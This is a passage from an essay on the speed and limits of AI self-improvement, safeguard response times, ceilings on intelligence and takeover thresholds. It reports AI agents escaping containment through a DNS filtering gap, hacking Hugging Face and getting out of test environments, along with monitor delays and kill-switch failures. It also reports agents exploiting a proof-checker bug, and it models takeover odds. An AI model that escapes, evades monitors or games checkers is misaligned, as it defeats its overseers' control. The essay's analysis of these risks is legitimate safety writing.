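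For enhanced humans, three doublings at one per generation would take 75 years, long enough for even a slow legislature to respond. Much of the extra danger that AI seems to pose compared with biological enhancement comes from its faster growth, and that part would disappear if a biological mind could improve as quickly.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that an AI that is harder to understand could still be the safer choice if it grows more slowly. A brain-inspired AI would be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, but for the same reason it might also be worse at improving itself. This argument is weaker now, because today's neural networks are already very hard to understand and developers still improve them quickly by changing the training process and trying again.

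### When AI speeds up the response

The table assumes that a safeguard takes 12 months however good AI gets. AI Impacts and Chan and colleagues both point out that AI could speed up safety work as well. To see how much this helps, start with a 12-month safeguard and a 12-month doubling time. Then suppose AI makes capability research s times as fast, and does the same for a share f of the safety work. The safeguard now takes 12 × (f/s + 1 − f) months and a doubling takes 12/s months, so

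doublings during the response = f + (1 − f) × s.

| Share of safety work that AI speeds up | Growth if AI makes research 4 times as fast | Growth if AI makes research 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Half | 5.7-fold | 91-fold |
| 90 percent | 2.5-fold | 4.3-fold |
| All | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The objection is therefore strong. If AI can speed up 90 percent of the safety work, capability grows 4.3-fold instead of 4,096-fold. But the tenth that AI can't speed up matters more as research accelerates. If AI made research 100 times as fast, capability would grow about 1,900-fold by the time people finished that tenth.

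The slow safeguards probably include passing laws, building secure facilities and persuading people. Chan and colleagues note that such measures can take years, so they want governments to start now and to have emergency plans ready before an intelligence explosion begins. They also mention, more speculatively, that AI could help develop brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. This use of enhancement wouldn't require anyone to become superintelligent.

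Whether people could trust the AI's help is less clear. An AI with bad goals is a poor choice for removing those goals, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem. Capability research may suffer less from an untrustworthy assistant, because a bad idea usually leads to a bad score, but a sabotaged safety test can give the same result as a sound test of a safe model.

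### How fast OpenAI responds

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of real response times. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes an agent that was working on an information-retrieval task in a restricted training environment on September 20. After failing to reach a search engine, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

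OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, after saying its AI agents had escaped. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades from the first pause were insufficient. According to 北京商报, the model's training already penalised this kind of escape, and OpenAI decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the old one.

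OpenAI has since become faster at stopping a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out the wider approach. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway.

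If the alarm took as long as it did in September and reviewers decided at once, a model would keep running for about 18 and a half minutes after escaping. That is quick for an organisation, but at 100 tokens per second, a model could produce about 110,000 tokens in that time. By the estimate used earlier, this is nearly two hours of a researcher's work. A group of 1,200 agents, like the one that hacked Hugging Face, could do about a year of one person's full-time work in the same 18 and a half minutes. The automatic stop should reduce this a lot if the monitors notice the escape.

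Fixing the underlying problem takes far longer than stopping a job. About four months passed between the Hugging Face hack in July and the measures OpenAI described in November. At the current pace, software efficiency nearly doubles in that time, though OpenAI's pauses presumably slowed its own progress.

People also can't respond to a problem until somebody notices it. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got out of the test environment. Two affected companies didn't know anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

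Faster detection costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company racing its rivals therefore has a reason to monitor as little of its work as possible.

Another approach is to do more of the safety work before capability grows. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a run is safe before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. According to the paper, these documents can't yet be as rigorous as the ones used in aviation or nuclear power. But the model doesn't become more capable while its developers are writing them, so a slow review delays training without letting the danger increase.

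### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and lower but still exceptionally high if governments intervene to slow it down. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) calls Hinton's own message at the event similarly chilling.

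In a podcast about a week later, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

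These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers, but they deserve some weight. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He is also well known for arguing in 2018 that AI would probably transform the world gradually rather than in a sudden jump, though gradual growth can still be fast.

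He estimates that a slowdown would reduce the risk but still leave a lot of it. This makes sense if developers don't yet know how to give AI good goals, because extra time helps only if people use it to learn how.

### The dangers of slow growth

Slow growth could also lead to a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI seizes power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state needs workers who pay taxes and soldiers who obey orders, so it has to keep them reasonably content. If AI gradually takes over this work, the state has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might still vote and protest, but with less influence.

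Each step could look sensible. A company may have to replace its staff with cheaper AI to survive, and a government that stopped its companies from doing this might fall behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of influence in one area to worsen losses in others, because rich companies can use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

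Both arguments are good reasons to think that slow growth isn't enough for safety, but not that fast growth would be safer. Fast growth would also replace workers, and it would leave even less time to find other ways to protect their interests. Enhanced humans would pose less of this threat because they would be few at first, and they would still need wages and want a say in government. AI can replace whole workforces because people can copy it cheaply, so even when growth is slow, this danger depends on the intelligence running on digital hardware.

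Slow growth also gives more developers time to catch up. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with three developers and 33 percent with twenty. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see an advantage in having several developers, because the world is then less exposed to a single AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether one misaligned system could do irreparable damage while the others still behaved well. It might be able to with engineered viruses, because defence against them is much slower than attack.

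Finally, people may get used to the danger. If AI becomes a little more capable every few months, each release that causes no disaster makes the next one look safer than it is. By the time the risk is serious, businesses and hospitals may depend on AI too heavily for anyone to switch it off. A sudden leap would be more frightening and so might prompt people to act, but by then the system might already be too powerful to stop.

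### Would a pause make later growth faster?

Some people oppose slowing AI down now because a delay could make later growth faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in 2023. He preferred that growth start early and proceed slowly, partly because waiting could create a larger "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

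Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. Governments ban larger training runs for three years, but factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, developers can make their next run eight times as large. Without the ban, they would have built models with two and four times the computing power first, and learned from each. Once AI is good enough to do research, the extra chips could also run eight times as many AI researchers.

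A pause still leaves more time overall, but it may add time well before the dangerous level and reduce the time near it. Suppose the climb from the first clear warnings to a dangerous system would take four years without a three-year pause but only two years after it. People gain three early years and lose two late ones. If a late year is worth three times as much for safety, because researchers can study something close to the real danger, the pause loses the equivalent of six early years and gains only three.

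This is a serious argument, but it depends on chips piling up during the pause. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models, and an agreement could also limit chip production. Some safety measures, such as new laws and better security, take years however capable AI is, so for those, a year of pausing early isn't necessarily less useful than a year of pausing later.

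In 2023, the argument was that developers should save their caution for when AI was closer to the dangerous level. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the research at leading companies and had broken out of several test environments. If time is most valuable near the dangerous level, the same argument may now favour slowing down.

A limit on the rate of growth would address the overhang more directly than a pause followed by unrestricted growth. Ord lists caps on monthly growth in capability among the possible restrictions, and Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider something similar. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an annual limit in 2023. If a response takes 12 months, the cap would have to be about 6 percent per month to keep capability from more than doubling in that time. Developers could then have any number of spare chips but would not be allowed to use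 them all at once. However, there is no agreed way to measure capability well enough to enforce the cap.

Constantin reports that Christiano's own, narrower proposal is for companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary with its stolen methods could race ahead, and the slowdown would achieve little. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under his proposal, developers could keep using their chips, so it needn't create much of a compute overhang. He admits that few people share his view.

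### If adoption sets the pace

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that faster progress in AI research would change the world nearly as quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption is usually the slowest part. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with safety rules slowing its spread most where mistakes would do the most harm.

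If they are right, the doubling time of capability is the wrong number to compare with the response time. A model that is 16 times as capable can't disrupt hospitals or power companies very much if none of them have adopted it. Chan and colleagues partly agree, saying that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

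The argument from slow adoption is strongest against predictions of sudden mass unemployment or an overnight industrial revolution. It is weaker against loss of control, which may not require customers. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were internal to OpenAI, and no outside organisation had adopted them. Adoption can also be very quick where it matters most for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic handed most of its coding over to AI in 16 months, and didn't have to rebuild any physical facilities to do so.

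Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that being very capable isn't the same as having power, and that an escaped AI would still have to overcome many obstacles. This is a reasonable point about how much capability a takeover would need, but slow adoption can weaken those obstacles. A careful hospital has to wait for a safety review before it uses a new model, while criminals and escaped agents don't. If attackers adopt new AI within days and defenders take years, the gap between them widens as AI improves, even though most of the economy has hardly changed.

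## Where the ceiling on intelligence might lie

Fast growth is much less dangerous if it soon stops. An intelligence explosion that ended slightly above the best human experts would still pose a hard problem, but a far smaller one than an explosion that continued for another twenty doublings. Researchers haven't agreed on a scale for intelligence, however, so "twenty doublings" has no settled meaning.

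### What does "twice as intelligent" mean?

One disagreement is about what to measure. Most AI researchers count how many test problems a system can solve. Ord contrasts this with François Chollet's 2019 argument that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By Chollet's standard, a language model that needs ten trillion words to learn a language is far less intelligent than a child who needs 100 million, even if the model eventually writes better.

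Even if researchers agreed on how to rank intelligences, they would still have to choose a numerical scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A program rated 2,800 that gains 50 points every year would take 56 years to double its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent would double about every 2.4 years. Ord points out that nobody has settled which scale is more natural, or whether there is a right answer, so "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning.

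Whether there is a ceiling can depend on the scale used. An AI that gets 99 percent of tasks right goes about 100 tasks between failures, and one that gets 99.99 percent right goes about 10,000. Reliability can't rise above 100 percent, but the number of tasks between failures has no upper limit. METR's widely used "time horizon" is somewhat similar. It measures the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Ord explains that an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still lack creativity or need far too many examples to learn anything new.

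Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale of intelligence. Any overall score depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted, and other choices could be just as plausible. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors that few humans would make. In their view, neither an obvious blunder nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has outstanding general intelligence.

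They are probably right, but we can still ask about ceilings one ability at a time. A mind might be close to the limit in chess and far from it in persuasion. The abilities that bring power matter most for risk.

### An ideal that nobody can build

The Legg-Hutter score avoids choosing a list of tasks by including every task that a computer could set. Each task has a weight that depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

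score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × expected reward on the task.

Each extra bit in a task's program halves the task's weight. A task with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

AIXI, the mathematical agent with the highest possible score, starts by treating every computable world as possible and simpler worlds as more likely. After each observation, it updates those probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. It sometimes explores, if what it learns is likely to be useful later. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program can still beat AIXI at a particular task, because AIXI is the best only on average.

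Even an ideal mind makes mistakes. A simplified version of one predicts a sequence of ones and zeros. It gives every possible rule a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the rule's length in bits, and predicts the digit whose rules have more total weight. Whenever it is wrong, it discards the rules that predicted the wrong digit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below the true rule's weight. If the true rule is 1,000 bits long, the total can halve at most 1,000 times, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. No predictor can do much better in general, because for any predictor, some rule of about that length makes it wrong about 1,000 times. A complicated world therefore takes a lot of evidence to understand, and greater intelligence can't entirely make up for missing evidence.

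Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including ones that run forever, and no method can always identify those. Computers can approximate it, but according to Genewein and colleagues, steady gains from brute-force approximations require very rapidly growing computing power. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a direct guide to building a modern engine.

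AIXI is a ceiling in theory, but we can't use it to estimate where real machines will stop. An engineer can calculate how close an engine is to its theoretical limit, but nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score of a person or a language model. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language could make one task's program 20 bits longer relative to another's, which would change their relative weights by a factor of about a million.

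### Six places where growth could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, starting with the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and would lose some unfair games. A perfect chess player who started without a queen and both rooks could lose to a good amateur. Chaotic systems are also hard to predict. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the air a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

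A mind may instead reach the limit of what its resources allow, even with the best possible hardware and algorithms. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so a mind that used all of it might be more intelligent than one that used only the Sun, but spreading that far would take a very long time. At a constant speed, doubling the travel time increases the volume within reach only eightfold. This is much slower than exponential growth, so for the foreseeable future a mind would be limited to resources near Earth.

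The type of hardware may impose a lower ceiling than physics does, so even the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of the physical limits. Genewein and colleagues note that large AI systems already risk spending more time moving data between chips and memory than calculating. Biological brains are another type of hardware, with slow signals and bulky wiring.

The type of algorithm may also impose a ceiling, since even the best possible neural network might use its computing power inefficiently. Every practical learning method makes assumptions about the world that help it learn quickly but may rule out ideas it needs later, and no amount of computing power would recover those ideas. Genewein and colleagues say today's models have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They think developers may be able to fix these problems without abandoning neural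 networks, though they don't consider the theoretical arguments for this conclusive.

Training data may have gaps that more text can't fill, because much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on context that nobody recorded. A very intelligent system could still lack skills that it had no way to learn.

Finally, growth may stall before any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. For example, the system might become so complicated that each improvement breaks something else.

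A ceiling could be hard to see coming. In the simplest model that Ord discusses,

growth rate = k × (1 − A/M),

where k is the growth rate without a ceiling, A is capability and M is the ceiling. When capability has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10 percent, although there is room for little more than three further doublings. Steady progress today is therefore weak evidence that there is a long way to go.

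The limits on intelligence itself, and on what a given amount of matter and energy can do, are the same for every mind. The hardware ceiling depends on what the mind is made of, while the ceilings on algorithms and training data depend mostly on how it originated. AI developers can try to get past any of these three ceilings by changing the chips, the learning method or the data. An enhanced human can get a better education, but is stuck with neurons and with roughly the way brains learn.

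### What physics allows

Genewein and colleagues list some limits that apply to any superintelligence.

| Kind of limit | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light | A very large mind is slow to coordinate its parts |
| Real time | Cells and economies change at their own pace | Some experiments take years |
| Moving matter | Building takes time, energy and materials | A finished design is not a finished factory |
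| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision | Some predictions will always be poor |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps | No computer will play provably perfect chess |
| Logic | No program can always tell whether another will finish | Some questions have no general method of solution |

They stress that we can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. None of these limits is obviously close to human ability, and we can check this for energy.

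Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

(Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy.) A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At the limit, that would pay for

20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

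In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated that a computer would probably need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second to match the brain's abilities, and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. An operation, such as multiplying two numbers, may erase many bits, so the table also shows the result if each operation erases 1,000 bits.

| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Possible increase at 20 watts, 1 erasure each | Possible increase at 20 watts, 1,000 erasures each |
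|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 700-million-fold | 700,000-fold |
| 10¹⁵ | 7-million-fold | 7,000-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 70,000-fold | 70-fold |

Even in the least favourable case, a machine could do 70 times as much computation as a brain on the same power. Machines can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase information. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second on 700 watts. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, that is about 240,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved by 50% every year, chips would take about 30 years to reach the limit. A computer that could reverse its steps could use even less energy, because it would need to erase much less information.

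However, a machine that does 7,000 times as much computation isn't 7,000 times as intelligent. On some tasks the extra computation may hardly help. The energy limit only makes it unlikely that human intelligence is close to a ceiling set by physics.

### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that there is no higher kind of understanding for a superintelligence to reach. His argument has three premises:

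1. Apart from limits on speed and memory, a brain can run any program that a computer can.
2. People can add as much speed and memory as any other mind has, by using technology.
3. Understanding something requires only the right program, enough speed and enough memory.

If these are true, humans can come to understand anything that any mind can. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch calling such claims "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", since they imply that part of the world has no explanation we could follow.

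An essay on the Oxford Martin School's website draws a different conclusion from the same idea. It argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible because a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process, given enough time and memory. If this is right, computers can in principle reach the human level. Roger Penrose disagrees that computers can imitate every physical process, and has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that they can't imitate. If so, brains could have a higher ceiling than computers. However, Penrose's main example was mathematical insight, and computers have recently become very good at mathematics.

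Readers of Deutsch's argument raise two objections. One is that nothing finite is universal, so a shortage of memory limits which ideas a mind can hold as well as how quickly it reaches them. Another reader replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that being able to run a program isn't the same as understanding it. A child can learn the rules for manipulating logical symbols and carry out every step of a calculation without any idea of what the calculation is for.

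Deutsch could answer that the child lacks the right program, not the right brain. He makes a similar argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the episode *David Deutsch*. Patel cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether those adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks most of them could learn it if they wanted to and acquired the necessary culture. Patel finds it simpler to suppose that some people are cognitively less powerful, and points out that identical twins raised in different families get similar IQ scores. Deutsch replies that researchers can't rule out other causes, such as some unnoticed trait that leads adoptive parents to treat both twins alike.

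Patel has the stronger argument, but who is right hardly matters for risk, because Deutsch's conclusion is about what people could do with unlimited time. Given enough memory, the chip in a washing machine is universal in the same sense, so a system can be universal without being likely to discover anything. Suppose an AI can do in a week what would take human scientists a century. Deutsch could correctly say that people could eventually have had all the same thoughts, but the AI would still be a century ahead. And if people kept up by connecting themselves to equally fast computers, the computers would be doing most of the thinking.

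The technology writer Kevin Kelly asks in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". He says that every other physical quantity is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and that its maximum might be only slightly above the human level. He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't beat specialised minds at everything.

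Kelly is right that a finite quantity has a maximum, but that is no reason to think the maximum is near the human level. Evolution stopped where it did partly because of the size of the birth canal and the amount of food a brain needs, which have nothing to do with the limits of thought. Kelly's point about trade-offs is better, but humans face them too, and a digital system can switch between specialised programs or run them all at once. There is also direct evidence from single abilities such as chess. Programs passed the best human players long ago, and a perfect player would be about a 60 to 1 favourite against a player with the highest human rating on record, if the estimated rating of 3600 for perfect play is right.

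### Can a model outgrow its teachers?

Another argument for a ceiling near the human level applies only to AI that learns from people. A model that learns to predict human writing does best by writing what a human would write, so it should end up about as good as the people it learned from.

This simple version is wrong for at least two reasons. First, some text is harder to predict than it was to write. A scientist can record the result of an experiment without knowing why it happened, but a model that could reliably predict the result would need to know more than the scientist did. Second, developers train models on more than human writing. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and learning from the moves its own search found.

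One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has a more careful version of the argument, called the abstraction barrier. On this view, AI can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones, because that takes a mind that experiences the world and can connect its experience to symbols. Lerchner imagines training a modern model on just as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation, the model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But no individual human got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. It took generations of people who could do experiments, so the thought experiment may mainly show how much progress depends on time and evidence.

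The results of 2026 are a better test. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is roughly a bound on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

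In early December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the proof passes three independent checkers. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and improved its presentation, but they credit the work to an internal Claude model.

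These results refute the claim that a model can't go beyond its training data, since nobody had written down the answers. Some apparent discoveries do turn out to be old. Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). But the other 18 were apparently new, and the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years.

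They refute the abstraction barrier less clearly, because a model could prove a famous theorem by combining existing ideas in a very long and clever way. It is hard to tell whether the Riemann proof does this. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At five minutes per page, one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to read it. At present people know that the theorem is true without knowing why, though Deutsch could say that they can understand the proof and merely need more time.

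Models have done worse at open-ended research. When Prime Intellect gave several of them an AI research problem, none produced a fundamentally new method. This result fits the abstraction barrier better than the proofs do, though most human researchers never invent a fundamentally new method either.

The ceiling may depend on feedback, which would explain this pattern. A model can practise proofs millions of times because a computer can check each one, but finding out whether a new research idea is good may take months of work. Ord warns that AI may level off in areas without a clear way to score answers, even with unlimited computing power. Human researchers have the same difficulty to some extent, but they get some feedback from years of trying things and seeing what works.

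Genewein and colleagues expect the shortage of good feedback to get worse as AI improves, because people can't easily grade work that is beyond them. Automated graders can be exploited. In one study, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some agents complained and eventually organised a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A system that learned from such a checker would get better at exploiting bugs without improving at mathematics.

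A ceiling on one model's intelligence wouldn't necessarily apply to a group of models. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if individual systems stopped improving near the human level, millions of them working together might still outperform any human organisation. Whether they would depends on the task. A large group can divide up a long proof, but if every member has the same poor judgement about which problems matter, adding members won't help much.

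### Limits that can move

Some limits in computer science are theorems, such as the proof that no program can always determine whether another program will finish. Others are only well-supported guesses, and one of the most important turned out to be wrong in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a guess about a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the hypothesis held that the number of steps must always grow at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed c above 1. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof,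 and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

If c were only 1.01, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 1.01ⁿ, or about 10⁴³, steps. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰, ten trillion times fewer but still far too many for any existing computer. So the refutation doesn't by itself make hard problems easy. But, as Fortnow explains, many results showing that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, and they have lost that support. Anyone who used those results to argue that a superintelligence couldn't do something would need a new argument.

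The more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open. The two are equal if computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Most computer scientists have long expected that they are not equal. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is too slow to settle the question, because 2^√n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

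We might not learn much about what AI can do even from a proof that P and NP differ. Such results are usually about the worst case, and people rarely need a perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem. A chess program can beat every living player even though it can't search every possible game. A useful ceiling would have to come from problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about those. They add that for many problems, the only way to find out how good a shortcut can be may be to look for one and try it.

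## How much intelligence a catastrophe would need

A mind can be dangerous while still far below the limits of intelligence. It only has to be capable enough to overcome whatever people do to stop it, and being more intelligent than that wouldn't help it do so.

This suggests a threshold. A misaligned system well below it would fail if it tried to take power from people. A system well above it would almost certainly succeed, so becoming even more capable would add little to the risk. In a simple version of this model,

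odds of success = (A/T)²,

where A is the system's capability and T is the threshold, the capability that gives it an even chance. Each doubling of capability makes the odds four times as good.

| Capability compared with the threshold | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One eighth | 1.5% |
| Half | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 80% |
| Eight times | 98.5% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9999% |

The square is only an illustration, but any steep curve gives a similar result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses an S-shaped curve to show how risk could rise steeply without a sudden jump, and stresses that its equation isn't calibrated.

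Raising the ceiling on intelligence from an eighth of the threshold to eight times the threshold would add 97 percentage points to the chance that a misaligned system at the ceiling succeeds. Raising it from eight times to 1,000 times would add only 1.5 points. This kind of risk therefore depends mostly on whether the ceiling is above the threshold, and very little on how far above it is.

The ceiling still affects how much good AI could do. A system might be able to overpower humanity but not to cure ageing, so a higher ceiling could bring large benefits with little extra risk. It also affects whether a later system could undo a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that the loss is permanent:

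chance of permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance that its effects are permanent + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe.

If a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening and a quarter of catastrophes have permanent effects, the chance of a catastrophe with permanent effects is 5 percent. Adding a 3 percent chance of gradually losing control without any catastrophe brings the total to 8 percent. Very capable AI could help survivors rebuild, which would lower the share of catastrophes with permanent effects, but it couldn't help if there were no survivors. And if the misaligned system were still in charge, a high limit on intelligence might mostly help it stay in charge, because it would have a head start on any rival.

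### Where a single threshold misleads

The model treats human defences as fixed, but people can use AI to improve them. If the threshold doubles as often as capability does, A/T never changes and the system's chances stay the same. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that we should therefore compare AI systems with people who have the latest tools. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

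Defences can improve faster than AI does and still be too weak. But if AI stopped improving slightly above the level of intelligence needed for a catastrophe, and people got through the dangerous period, better defences could eventually raise that level beyond what AI can reach.

The capability needed also depends on the degree of harm. Shutting down a hospital's computers takes less than killing a million people, which takes less than ruling the survivors. A terrorist might need only one weapon that works. An AI with long-term goals would also have to survive its own attack, and if it killed everyone before it could run power stations without them, it would soon lose its electricity. It would therefore have a reason to wait until it was well past the level needed for mass killing.

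Even a system far above the threshold might not cause a catastrophe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength don't guarantee one. The paper examines several worlds. In the bleakest, a powerful superintelligence has no long-term stake in humanity's future. In another, it is too strong for people to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. A superintelligence that lived off a population would have some reason to keep it alive and productive. But this protection gets weaker as AI improves, because cheap copies could replace human workers. People who survived only because they were useful would also still have lost control.

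Nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be any whole number of doublings from one to ten above the best humans. Each extra doubling of the ceiling then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance that the ceiling is above the threshold. So the height of the ceiling matters more to us than it would if we knew where the threshold was.

### Threats that people have already made

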